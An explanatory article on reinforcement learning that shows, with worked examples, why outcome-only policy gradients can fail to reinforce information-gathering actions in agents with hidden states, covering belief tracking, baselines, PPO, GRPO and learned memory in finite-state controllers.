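# Why reward gradients can fail to reinforce informative actions in sequential decision agents

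## Policy gradients, hidden states and beliefs

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a score called the reward, and the training procedure makes actions that led to high reward more likely. Many agents built on large language models now learn this way, and many of them need to gather information before they can act well. A research assistant searches before it answers, a coding agent reads files before it edits them, and a medical agent questions a patient before it makes a diagnosis. Searching, reading and questioning are informative actions here, meaning that their main use is the observation they bring.

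The usual training method scores only the final answer (the outcome reward), so an informative action can earn credit only through what the agent later does with the result. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models on two question-asking tasks and found that the reward rose while the informativeness of the questions stalled or fell. Explaining how this can happen requires a mathematical model of a decision problem with a hidden state, and the rule by which reward changes behaviour.

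### An agent that diagnoses by asking

An agent might see a patient with a dry cough without knowing whether the cause is an infection or a side effect of a blood-pressure medicine. On each turn, it can ask a question or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the consultation. The agent receives a reward of 1 for the right diagnosis, 0 for the wrong one, and nothing for asking questions.

Formally, this is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a hidden state (the true cause of the cough), a set of actions (the questions and the diagnoses), observations (the patient's replies) and a reward. It also specifies the probabilities of the next state and the next observation after each action. The hidden state can stay fixed, like the cause of a cough during a consultation, or change with the agent's actions, as when a coding agent edits a file.

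The agent cannot see the state, so it has to choose actions based on its history, which is everything it has done and observed so far. The latest reply alone is generally not enough, since a "yes" can't be interpreted without the question. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action after each history, and here it is a neural network with adjustable parameters. A rollout is one complete run from the first complaint to the final diagnosis.

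Researchers train real systems on problems like this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) presents three simulated examples. In the acute-diagnosis task, the agent may request any of 18 yes-or-no findings about a patient with chest or abdominal pain, and must choose one of five courses of action within 12 turns. The hidden state is the severity of the illness. Each question reduces the reward by 0.03, so an action worth 0.90 yields 0.81 after three questions.

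Other versions are larger. In the *EvoClinician* (2026) benchmark, the hidden state is the patient's entire case file, and the agent may stop at any point to submit a diagnosis. *TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses published rare-disease cases. Its consultations typically involve 20–30 decisions, and the agent can choose from 21 physical examinations, 42 tests and eight specialist departments.

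### Belief

A history can get long, but an agent can summarize it with a much smaller object called the belief, which is the probability of each possible hidden state given the history. Baisero and Amato (2021) note in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that the belief is a sufficient statistic for optimal control, which means an agent that knows the correct belief can act optimally without remembering the rest of the history.

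Suppose that 40% of such patients have the side effect and 60% have an infection. The agent asks whether the cough began after a change of medicine. Patients with the side effect answer yes 90% of the time, and patients with an infection answer yes 20% of the time, by coincidence. If this patient says yes, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(side effect | yes) = (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

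The belief in a side effect has risen from 0.40 to 0.75, so the likelier diagnosis is now a side effect rather than an infection. A "no" would have lowered the belief to 0.04 / 0.52, or about 0.08. Without asking, the agent's best guess is "infection", which is right 60% of the time. An agent that asks and then names the likelier cause is right 84% of the time (36% of patients say yes and have the side effect, and 48% say no and have an infection). Asking whether the cough disturbs the patient's sleep would not change the belief if both causes make a yes equally likely.

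A neural network does not necessarily carry out this calculation. Belief tracking means using new observations to revise the belief and the decisions that follow. Training has to produce or improve this skill, and the agent may be bad at it.

### The policy gradient

Write θ for the parameters of the policy, τ for a rollout, p(τ) for its probability and R(τ) for its reward. The trainer wants to raise the expected reward

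J(θ) = Σ p(τ) R(τ)

where the sum runs over all possible rollouts and p(τ) depends on θ. The gradient ∇J is the direction in parameter space in which J rises fastest. Nobody can add up all possible consultations, so the trainer needs a form of ∇J that sampled rollouts can estimate. The log-derivative identity supplies it. The derivative of log p is ∇p / p, so ∇p = p ∇log p, and therefore

∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇p(τ) = Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log p(τ) ]

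The last expression is an average over rollouts of the current policy. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2001) gives the same derivation and traces the technique to 1960s work on simulation.

One more step makes it practical. The probability of a rollout is a product: the chance of this hidden state, times the policy's probability π(aₜ | hₜ) for each action aₜ after history hₜ, times the chance of each observation. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The patient's illness and the patient's replies do not depend on θ once the actions are fixed, so their terms have zero gradient and drop out, which leaves

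∇J = E[ R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

The trainer therefore needs no model of patients. It runs the agent many times and, after each run, shifts the parameters to make every action in that run more likely, in proportion to the reward. This is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Baxter and Bartlett credit to Ronald Williams (1992).

Every action in the rollout gets the same multiplier. If the agent asks about sleep and then guesses right, REINFORCE strengthens both the question and the guess, whether or not the question helped. Undeserved credit cancels out over many rollouts, but only on average. This is part of the credit assignment problem, which *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines as working out, from limited experience, how much an action affects an outcome. The formula above is exact as an expectation, but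 the trainer has to estimate it from a sample. When a useful question fails to become more common, the true gradient for it may be small, or it may be large enough but poorly estimated, and these two problems need different fixes.

Baxter and Bartlett designed their algorithm, GPOMDP, for agents that run indefinitely. It keeps a running sum of the ∇log π terms, multiplies that sum by a factor β (between 0 and 1) at every step, and multiplies each new reward by the current sum. A reward that comes k steps after an action's immediate reward therefore credits the action with weight βᵏ. Values of β near 1 give an estimate close to the true gradient but with high variance, and lowering β reduces the variance but introduces bias. With β at 0.9, a question whose answer leads to a reward twenty steps later gets about 12% of the credit for that reward.

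### Subtracting a baseline

A standard way to reduce the noise is to subtract some number b, the baseline, from the reward before multiplying. This looks as if it should change the gradient. It does not, provided that b is the same whichever action the agent takes. At a given history the extra term averages to

Σ π(a | h) b ∇log π(a | h) = b Σ ∇π(a | h) = b ∇(1) = 0

with the sums running over actions. The probabilities of the actions add up to 1 whatever θ is, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The step that needs care is taking b outside the sum. The baseline may depend on the history. It may even depend on the patient's true illness, because the agent chooses from the history alone. It may not depend on the action itself, nor in general on anything that the action brings about, such as the reply to the very question whose credit is at stake.

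The cough example shows the effect in numbers. Let the agent ask the medicine question half the time and otherwise diagnose infection at once, and let one parameter control the choice, with the probability of asking equal to 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). Then ∇log π is +0.5 for asking and −0.5 for not asking. Suppose that the agent uses the reply well, so that the two choices succeed 84% and 60% of the time. Without a baseline the expected gradient is

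0.5 × 0.5 × 0.84 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.06

With the average reward, 0.72, as the baseline it is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06

However, the variance of a single-rollout estimate falls from about 0.18 to about 0.05. Its standard deviation is still more than three times the gradient being estimated, even though the problem has only one question and two diseases.

Baxter and Bartlett mention a related simplification that goes back to Williams. The trainer can leave rewards that arrived before an action out of that action's multiplier, because the action cannot influence them.

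### Value, action value and advantage

The natural baseline is the reward that the agent can expect from where it stands. Three definitions make this precise. The value of a history, V(h), is the expected reward still to come after h if the agent goes on with its current policy. The action value, Q(h, a), is the same expectation if the agent first takes action a and then goes on with its current policy. The advantage is the difference:

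A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

The advantage measures how much better an action does than the policy's average at that point. For a question, Q is the average value of the histories that the possible replies would create. In the cough example, that is 0.48 × 0.75 for a yes plus 0.52 × 0.92 for a no, or 0.84. If the agent asks half the time, V is 0.72, so asking has an advantage of +0.12 and an immediate diagnosis has an advantage of −0.12.

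These quantities give the policy gradient its most useful form. Averaging R(τ) over all the ways in which a rollout can continue after hₜ and aₜ gives Q, apart from reward already earned, which acts as a baseline. Subtracting V is another baseline. Hence

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ) A(hₜ, aₜ) ]

This is the policy gradient theorem with a baseline. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero et al., 2026) states it for policies that depend on the history, and includes a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. A short consultation does not need a discount factor.

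V, Q and A are all defined under the current policy, so they describe what happens if the agent continues as it does now, with its present habits and mistakes, rather than what happens under the best continuation. Suppose that the agent asks the medicine question and then diagnoses infection whatever the patient says. The action value of asking is now 0.60 instead of 0.84, even though the patient, the question and the reply are the same as before. The value of information is usually defined as the rise in expected reward from deciding with a piece of information instead of without it, assuming that the decision-maker uses the information well. The advantage in the policy gradient is defined without that assumption.

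### PPO and GRPO

No trainer knows the advantages exactly, and the two algorithms most common in this literature estimate them differently.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization, or PPO. PPO trains a second model, the critic, to predict V, and estimates advantages by comparing the rewards that followed an action with the critic's predictions (often through generalized advantage estimation, a weighted blend of such comparisons over several steps). It also reuses each batch of rollouts for several updates, during which the policy can drift too far from the one that produced the data. To limit this drift, PPO computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and clips it, typically to the range 0.8 to 1.2. Once an action with a positive estimated advantage has become 20% more likely, the objective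 gives no further incentive to raise its probability on that batch. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalized score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. Clipping limits the size of an update, but whether a question becomes more or less likely still depends on the sign of its estimated advantage.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without the critic. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), for training on mathematics problems. They gave two reasons for dropping the critic. It is typically about as large as the policy, which costs memory and computation, and a reward that arrives only at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one) makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO instead samples a group of rollouts for the same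 problem, 64 in the original work and eight in Murphy and Saenz's clinical tasks, and computes for each rollout

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Every token of the rollout receives this one number. The clipped objective from PPO stays.

With a reward of 0 or 1, as in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), the advantages depend only on how many rollouts in the group succeeded. If four of eight diagnoses are right, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one is right, it gets about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on problems where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If all eight rollouts get the same reward, every numerator is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group.

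The group mean is almost a valid baseline, but it includes the rollout's own reward and so depends slightly on the actions in that rollout. Before the division by the standard deviation, this multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/G for a group of G rollouts, or seven eighths for a group of eight, without changing its direction. The division is a bigger change because it alters how much each problem counts relative to the others.

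### Language models as policies

A language model fits this scheme with little adjustment. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) divides the model's actions into text, which doesn't change the environment, and structured actions such as tool calls, which either fetch information from the environment or change it. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes the usual loop. The model writes its reasoning, then an action. The environment executes the action and returns an observation, and the model receives a single reward for success at the end of the episode. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) likewise uses only the final reward to train a tool-calling agent.

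The model produces its output token by token, so the log-probability of a turn is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the policy gradient applies to each token. The simulated patient's replies are in the same transcript, but the model did not choose them, so Murphy and Saenz mask them out of the gradient. The derivation requires this masking because its observation terms dropped out. In their outcome-only runs, everything the model wrote (the question, the reasoning about the reply and the diagnosis) has the same advantage.

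Belief is harder to locate in a language model, which need not store a number like the 0.75 computed above. Zou and colleagues treat belief as an analytical abstraction. They split the agent's behaviour into action selection, which picks an action given the current belief, and belief tracking, which updates that belief using the action and the new observation. Belief tracking is partly visible in MediQ, one of their two test tasks, where the agent keeps a score between 0 and 1 for each candidate diagnosis and revises the scores after each reply from a simulated patient. Action selection and belief tracking use the same parameters. The log-probability of a rollout contains one sum over the actions chosen and another over the belief updates, and a single outcome reward multiplies both.

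## Why a question earns credit only if its answer is used

The same final score trains the agent both to ask questions and to interpret the answers. A question that would help a good decision-maker can therefore earn no credit if the agent doesn't use the answer.

### Value to an ideal decision-maker and value to the agent

The decision analyst Ronald Howard introduced the value of information in 1966. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, formalize it with a decision-maker who, after each observation o, makes the decision d with the highest expected reward. The value of the observation is the average reward from deciding this way, minus the reward of the best decision without it:

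ideal value = Σ Pr(o) max_d E[R | d, o] − max_d E[R | d]

where the sum runs over the possible observations. For the question about the cough, this is 0.84 − 0.60 = 0.24. A test that revealed the cause with certainty would be worth 0.40, and no question about this patient can be worth more. The ideal value is also never negative. Lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, give the reason: at worst, the decision-maker does what she would have done anyway, and then the information is worth zero.

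An agent in training does not always make the best decision. What it gains from the same observation depends on its own policy π, which takes the place of the maximum:

current value = Σ Pr(o) Σ π(d | o) E[R | d, o] − Σ π(d | no question) E[R | d]

The inner sum and the last one run over decisions. The question's current value is 0 for an agent that ignores the reply. An agent that has the replies backwards, diagnosing infection after a yes and a side effect after a no, is right only 16% of the time. The current value is then −0.44 compared with diagnosing infection without asking.

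The policy gradient depends only on the current value, because an action's advantage is calculated as if the agent will keep following its current policy. When an agent asks with probability p and otherwise decides at once, the advantage of asking is (1 − p) times the current value, less any cost. In the cough example, this gives +0.12, which is half of 0.24.

In *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026) propose assigning credit by the ideal value of information, which is how much it changes the return the agent could achieve, rather than the return of its current policy. In their example, a robot replacing a circuit board has to look at the cables before it unplugs them, but the look helps only hundreds of steps later, when each cable must go back into the right socket. They have not yet implemented their estimator of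 this value.

### A two-step example

In a smaller problem than the cough, it is possible to follow the whole course of training. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The agent asks about it with probability p, at a cost c, and receives a reliable reply. It then answers in line with the reply with probability m, and otherwise gives the wrong answer. If it does not ask, it guesses, and is right half the time. A right answer earns 1. The expected reward is

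J = p(m − c) + (1 − p) × 1/2 = 1/2 + p(m − 1/2 − c)

and its derivatives are

∂J/∂p = m − 1/2 − c

∂J/∂m = p

Suppose asking reduces the reward by 0.1 and the agent is barely better than chance at using the reply, with m = 0.55. Then ∂J/∂p is −0.05, so training makes the agent ask less. For an agent that always follows the evidence, asking raises the expected reward by 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Asking increases the expected reward only when m is above 0.6.

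The derivative with respect to m is smaller when the agent asks less often, because getting better at using replies raises the reward only in rollouts that contain a reply. The learning signal for asking therefore depends on how well the agent uses replies, and the signal for using replies depends on how often it asks. This mutual dependence is the coupling between informative actions and belief tracking.

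*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a chicken-and-egg problem for agents that explore a new environment and then carry out a task there. A robot chef has a reason to look for the ingredients only if it already knows how to cook with them, but it can learn to cook only after finding them. If the robot explores well and then cooks badly, the low reward discourages it from exploring that way again.

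### Why the agent escapes, slowly

A negative gradient on p need not be permanent, because m is also changing. Let u and v be the parameters that the trainer adjusts, with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) and m = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)). If the trainer follows the exact gradient in very small steps, and t is the number of updates times the step size, then

du/dt = p(1 − p)(m − 1/2 − c)

dv/dt = m(1 − m)p

Since p is always positive, v always rises, and m rises with it. The agent could still fail to escape if p shrank so fast that m stalled before reaching the break-even point, 1/2 + c. Dividing one equation by the other rules this out:

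du/dv = −(1 − p)(1/2 + c − m) / (m(1 − m))

If c is below 1/2, the break-even point is below 1, so v has to change by only a finite amount to reach it. The right-hand side stays bounded during that change, so u can fall only by a finite amount, p stays above a positive lower bound, and m reaches the break-even point in finite time. After that, asking increases expected reward, so p rises too, and the agent ends up asking almost always and using the answer.

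The escape can take a long time, though. With c = 0.1, a starting m of 0.55 and a step size of 0.1, an agent that begins by asking half the time reaches the break-even point after about 17 updates. One that begins by asking 1% of the time needs about 850, and roughly 7,600 before it asks half the time. Most of this delay comes from the factor p in the equation for v, which makes the agent learn slowly from replies that it rarely gets. Poor use of the replies is only part of the reason, since an agent that used them perfectly from the start would still need about 2,700 updates to go from 1% to 50%. The negative gradient does little direct damage here, lowering the rate of asking only from 1% to 0.98%.

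Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) found the same kind of factor in *Ray Interference*, using a problem with two contexts, each with one right action. Under supervised learning, the agent learns a context at a rate proportional to 1 − J, where J is its success rate there. When the agent learns from its own attempts, the rate is proportional to J(1 − J). The extra J appears because an agent that rarely succeeds produces little to learn from. This factor creates points away from the optimum where the gradient is zero, with plateaus near them. A plateau where progress slows to a rate ε adds on the order of 1/ε steps. Training often runs into the flattest plateaus only if the two contexts also compete for shared parameters. The two-step example has no such competition, but a neural network that uses the same weights for asking and interpreting might.

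Zou and colleagues proved a related result for their model of language-model agents. Under its assumptions, an agent that starts with uninformative actions and poor belief tracking stays in that state for a minimum number of updates. The result doesn't rule out escape after that.

### When questions drop out of the data

The analysis so far assumes the exact gradient, but a trainer has only a batch of rollouts. At p = 0.01, a batch of 64 contains no question with probability 0.99^64, or about 53%. Such a batch has no replies, so m cannot improve. The trainer also cannot compare asking with not asking. If it subtracts the batch's average reward, the 64 multipliers sum to zero, and since every rollout made the same choice, u does not change. At p = 0.001, 94% of batches contain no question.

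The other batches are not much better. At p = 0.01, they usually contain a single question, and the agent answers wrongly after it 45% of the time. For a batch of 64 and a baseline of 1/2, the standard deviation of the estimated gradient on u is more than twelve times the gradient. A few unlucky failures can make the agent ask even less often, so later batches contain even fewer questions.

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) shows that how much harm sampling does depends on the update rule, in a simpler problem where every action has a fixed reward. The paper compares the ordinary policy gradient with two variants, the natural policy gradient and a normalized one, which rescale the update to learn faster. With exact gradients, all three find the best action, and the variants find it exponentially faster. With sampled gradients,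 the ordinary method still finds the best action (its shortfall tends to zero in probability), but each variant has some chance of settling permanently on a bad one. The natural policy gradient can make an action it happened to sample so probable that better actions are no longer sampled. Mei and colleagues note that many people regard PPO as a version of this method.

The guarantee for the ordinary method does not carry over directly to the two-step example, where the reward for asking changes as m changes.

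### Two clues that are useless alone

The two-step agent needs only one reply to know the answer. Learning to ask is harder when pieces of information are useful only together. Suppose an agent must determine whether two programs can exchange data, which they can do only if they use the same file format. Each program is equally likely to use either of two formats. Knowing one program's format leaves the chance that they can exchange data at 50%, while knowing both formats gives the answer. This is the exclusive-or of two bits, which *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) uses as a counterexample to the idea that each further observation brings less new information than the one before.

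Economists would call the two clues complements. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) contrasts complements with substitutes, such as a barometer reading and a look at the clouds. Each of these is probably worth less to someone who already has the other.

Let the agent look up each clue independently with probability p, at no cost, and let m be the probability that it answers correctly when it has both. With one clue or none it guesses. Then

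J = 1/2 + p²(m − 1/2)

∂J/∂p = 2p(m − 1/2)

∂J/∂m = p²

With two clues, the gradient on p depends on p. If an agent uses evidence perfectly but looks up each clue 1% of the time, ∂J/∂p is 0.01, compared with 0.5 in the one-clue problem without a cost. ∂J/∂m is p², or 0.0001. Only about 0.6% of 64-rollout batches contain a rollout in which the agent looks up both clues.

This gets much worse if looking up each clue reduces the reward by c. The gradient on p becomes 2p(m − 1/2) − 2c, which is at most p − 2c even if the agent uses evidence perfectly. At c = 0.1, every agent that looks up each clue less than 20% of the time will learn to do so less and less, although looking up both and using them perfectly would add 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to its expected reward. Improving m can't reverse this, so unlike the one-clue agent, this agent never escapes, even with exact gradients. The trap depends on the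 agent looking up the two clues independently and with the same probability. If the agent instead has a separate parameter for seeking the second clue once it has the first, and already uses evidence well, the argument for a slow escape applies again.

Methods that choose tests one at a time, without any policy gradient, have the same weakness. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (Bingham, 2026) analyses a rule that scores each available medical test by its expected information about the diagnosis, minus a cost penalty, and stops when no test has a positive score. With two exclusive-or clues, each scores below zero at the start, so the rule selects neither. Bingham reports that many cost-aware methods end up acquiring nothing. He also proves that clues can be complements when the target is just a sum of normally distributed features plus noise, so the problem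 also occurs outside logical puzzles.

### How coupling differs from other obstacles

An agent might also fail to ask because it has never tried asking, but that is not the initial problem in the two-step example. An agent with p = 0.5 asks in half of its rollouts, and its gradient on p is still −0.05. Asking more often does not change that gradient directly, and it helps only if the agent learns from the additional replies.

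Sparse reward is another common explanation, which in this literature usually means a reward that is zero until the end of a long task. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, argue against treating sparsity as the cause. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step makes it no longer sparse, but credit assignment stays exactly as hard. They propose measuring how much information the agent's actions carry about its later reward, given the situation, and call a problem information-sparse if this amount is tiny for every policy the agent might start with.

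The measure fits the two-step example well if asking carries no penalty. For an agent that asks half the time, the choice of whether to ask carries about 0.31 bits of information about the reward when m = 1, and only 0.002 bits when m = 0.55. If asking subtracts 0.1 from the reward, however, the reward shows exactly whether the agent asked, because only an agent that asked can score 0.9 or −0.1. The measure is then a full bit at any m, even when the agent's own mistakes make the gradient point away from asking.

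Coupling can also occur when the reward is correct. In the two-step example, J is highest when the agent always asks and always follows the reply, so the reward favors the right behavior. If c were above 1/2, asking would not be worthwhile even for an agent that always followed the reply, and the agent would be right to stop asking.

### Small, noisy and biased gradients

Three faults in the training signal can keep an informative action from becoming more common. The true gradient may be small, or even negative. It may be large enough but lost in sampling noise. Or the gradient estimate may be biased, meaning its average over many batches differs from the true gradient.

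Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general result about small gradients for models that give a single response to a prompt. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's responses to that prompt, then

size of the gradient ≤ 6 L γ σ^(2/3)

where L is the length of the response in tokens and γ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. If nearly all the responses earn the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, however bad that reward is. Three of the seven text-generation datasets that they examined had many prompts of this kind. Raising the learning rate did not solve the problem. A short phase of supervised training on good responses worked better, and on some datasets 1% of the prompts was enough to recover 96% of the reward that supervised training on all of them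 made possible.

Rewards can vary widely without producing a useful gradient. An agent that guesses the hidden bit has a reward with a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible for a reward between 0 and 1. Its gradient for asking can be zero, because the reward varies with the luck of the guess and hardly at all with whether the agent asks.

Collecting four times as many rollouts halves the standard deviation of the gradient estimate, and a better baseline can reduce it further, but neither changes the true gradient, which may be small or negative. For the two-step agent with p = 0.5 and m = 0.55, the true gradient on u is −0.0125. With 64 rollouts the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.03, so its sign is not much better than a coin flip. With 100,000 rollouts the trainer can be confident that the gradient is negative, which means that following it will make the agent ask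 less. For asking to raise the expected reward, the trainer has to improve the agent's use of replies or change the reward.

More data doesn't remove bias either, such as the bias from GPOMDP's factor β. Suppose the agent uses evidence perfectly but answers twenty steps after it had the chance to ask. With β at 0.9, the trainer counts the 0.1 penalty for asking in full, but only about 12% of the 0.5 that the reply adds to the final reward. It therefore estimates the question's value at about −0.04 when the true value is +0.4, and a bigger batch only makes that wrong estimate more precise. Bias can also favour a question. Strauss and colleagues warn that their proposed credit would tend to be too high in practice, because it takes the largest of several noisy estimates.

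An experimenter could tell these faults apart by freezing the policy, forcing it to ask in half of a large set of rollouts, preventing it from asking in the other half, and comparing the average rewards. The difference is the current value of the question minus any reward lost by asking it. If the difference is close to zero or negative, the experimenter could give the same replies to a better interpreter. A large improvement would mean that the question is good and the agent is failing to use the answer. If the difference is clearly positive from the start, the trainer's estimates are at fault. They are noisy if they scatter widely around the right value and biased if they are wrong on average.

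## Two early cases: learning to remember and learning to explore

Researchers found this coupling in two other settings before they trained language models to ask questions. In *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs* (presented in 2002, posted online in 2025), Aberdeen and Baxter found it in agents that had to learn what to remember. Liu and colleagues found it in agents that get one chance to explore an environment before their rewards count. The memory result concerns a true gradient of zero, while the exploration result mainly concerns how many samples an agent needs.

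### A controller with its own memory

Aberdeen and Baxter's agents had a memory that was always in one of a fixed number of states, and training had to determine what each state would represent. Unlike a language model, they had no transcript to look back over. An agent with this kind of memory is a finite-state controller. On each step it receives an observation y and moves from its current memory state g to a new state h with probability ω(h | g, y). It then takes action u with probability μ(u | h, y). The memory rule ω has parameters φ, and the action rule μ has parameters θ. The trainer adjusts both sets by policy gradient to raise the average reward per step.

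With enough memory states, a controller can come arbitrarily close to the optimal policy. In practice, controllers with small random starting parameters did not learn to use their memory on any non-trivial problem. Theorem 4 in the paper covers an idealized version of that starting point. It has two conditions, which must hold for all memory states, observations and actions:

ω(h | g, y) = ω(h | g′, y)

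μ(u | h, y) = μ(u | h′, y)

The memory update does not depend on what is already in memory, and the actions do not depend on memory. The gradient of the average reward with respect to φ is then exactly zero.

Memory affects the reward only through the actions. If the actions ignore memory, that alone makes the gradient on φ zero, because changing the memory rule cannot change the reward. The condition on memory updates matters because it also makes the memory useless to the action rule. An update that ignores the old contents can store at most the latest observation, which the action rule already receives.

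A small example puts numbers on this. Suppose that a sign points left or right with equal chance, and that the agent must turn the same way at a junction n steps later. It has two memory states. It records the sign correctly with probability (1 + a)/2, keeps its memory state on each later step with probability (1 + c)/2, and turns the way its memory indicates with probability (1 + b)/2. The probability of a correct turn is

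J = 1/2 + a cⁿ b / 2

and its derivatives for recording and reading are

∂J/∂a = cⁿ b / 2

∂J/∂b = a cⁿ / 2

A value of 0 for a, b or c means pure chance. The theorem's conditions correspond to b = 0 and c = 0, which make every derivative zero, including the one for c. Small positive values increase the derivatives only slightly. If a, b and c are all 0.1 and the junction is five steps away, ∂J/∂a is 0.0000005. An agent with the same a and b that never lost its memory state would have a derivative of 0.05, 100,000 times larger.

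### When the failure is permanent

The gradient on the memory rule may not stay zero, because the action rule is changing too. Aberdeen and Baxter note that a single update may break the theorem's conditions. That update can break only the condition on actions, since the memory rule has zero gradient and so does not change.

Whether this happens depends on how often the controller visits each memory state. If it enters one state more often than another after some observation, the action probabilities in the more common state receive a larger update, so the agent acts slightly differently in the two states. Because its actions now depend on memory, the gradient on the memory rule is generally no longer zero.

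Aberdeen and Baxter describe the exact conditions for permanent failure as slightly more restrictive than those of the theorem, and leave them to a technical report. One case of permanent failure results from symmetry. In most of their experiments every parameter starts at zero, which makes all choices equally likely. If the controller can also move from any memory state to any other, its memory states are interchangeable. The exact gradient then changes the action probabilities by the same amount in every memory state and leaves the memory rule unchanged. The states remain interchangeable after every update, so the agent can learn to react to its latest observation but never learns to remember earlier ones.

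Noise in a sampled gradient would push the controller off this exact point, but the controller would still be in a region where the gradients are tiny. Controllers with small random parameters start in this region.

### Sparse connections and the Heaven/Hell test

The remedy is to connect each memory state to only a few others, chosen at random before training begins, and to give the controller many memory states to make up for the lost flexibility. Different sequences of observations then tend to lead to different memory states, even with an untrained memory rule. Because the memory holds some information from the start, the action rule can improve by using it. Once the actions depend on memory, the memory rule also gets a useful gradient.

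Aberdeen and Baxter tested this on a problem called Heaven/Hell. The agent starts in one of two worlds with equal chance and can observe everything except which world it is in. To reach heaven, it has to visit a signpost that shows the right direction, remember that direction and turn that way at a later junction. Three memory states would be enough in theory, but the controllers had 20. In the sparse version, each memory state had three outgoing connections. In the dense version, the controller could move between any two states.

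They also computed the gradient in two ways. GAMP calculates it from a known model of the environment, without sampling. IState-GPOMDP, which extends Baxter and Bartlett's GPOMDP to agents with memory, estimates it from experience, and they used ten million steps for each estimate. The best possible policy earns one reward every 11 steps, or about 0.0909 per step.

| Gradient | Connections | Average reward per step | Runs that reached 0.05 |
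|---|---|---|---|
| From a model (GAMP) | Sparse | 0.0901 | 10 of 10 |
| From a model (GAMP) | Dense | 0.00005 | 0 of 10 |
| From samples (IState-GPOMDP) | Sparse | 0.0649 | 8 of 10 |
| From samples (IState-GPOMDP) | Dense | 0.00018 | 0 of 10 |

The dense GAMP runs rule out sampling noise as the explanation, because GAMP's gradient has no sampling noise and was still zero to within numerical precision. Discounting does not explain the sampled failures either. With β at 0.99, a reward that arrives 11 steps after an action is still credited to it at about 90% of full weight. Noise does matter with a sparse controller, where the sampled version failed in two of ten runs and GAMP, the model-based version, failed in none.

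Memory raised the average reward in a second problem, in which a robot with faulty sensors finds its way through a maze. An agent without memory averaged a reward of 0.0135 per step. With 20 sparsely connected memory states and sampled gradients, the average was 0.0215. A third algorithm, which reduces noise by tracking the probability of each memory state instead of sampling one, raised this to 0.0226 with half as many steps per gradient estimate. But it still needed sparse connections, because allowing more than three per memory state caused failures from small initial gradients.

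### Later work on learned memory

Sparse connections have a cost. Boularias and Chaib-draa (2009), in *Predictive Representations for Policy Gradient in POMDPs*, point out that adding memory states adds parameters, which can delay convergence. They also show that a learned memory can create a trap where the gradient is not small at all. In their example an agent can exit left for a reward of 1/2 or right for a reward of 1. With probability x it enters a memory state in which it exits left with probability y. Otherwise it enters another memory state, in which it exits right with probability 1 − y. Its expected reward is

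V = xy/2 + (1 − x)(1 − y)

The best policy has x = y = 0 and earns 1. However, the derivative with respect to x is 3y/2 − 1, and with respect to y it is 3x/2 − 1. If both probabilities start above 2/3, gradient ascent raises them to 1, where the agent earns only 1/2. The task itself does not create this second maximum. When Boularias and Chaib-draa describe the same choice directly by the probabilities of going left and right, the best policy is the only maximum.

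More recent agents often begin with a memory that already contains useful information. In *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?*, Li, Huang and Duan (2026) trained transformers to fly a simulated drone along a set path. They blocked the part of the gradient that flows back through memory without changing what the policy could remember. When the drone could not observe its velocity and had to infer it from past positions, blocking this gradient raised the tracking error by 34%, while limiting the policy to its latest observation raised the error by 107%. The gradients came from differentiating the simulator's physics, so the experiment does not test sampled policy gradients.

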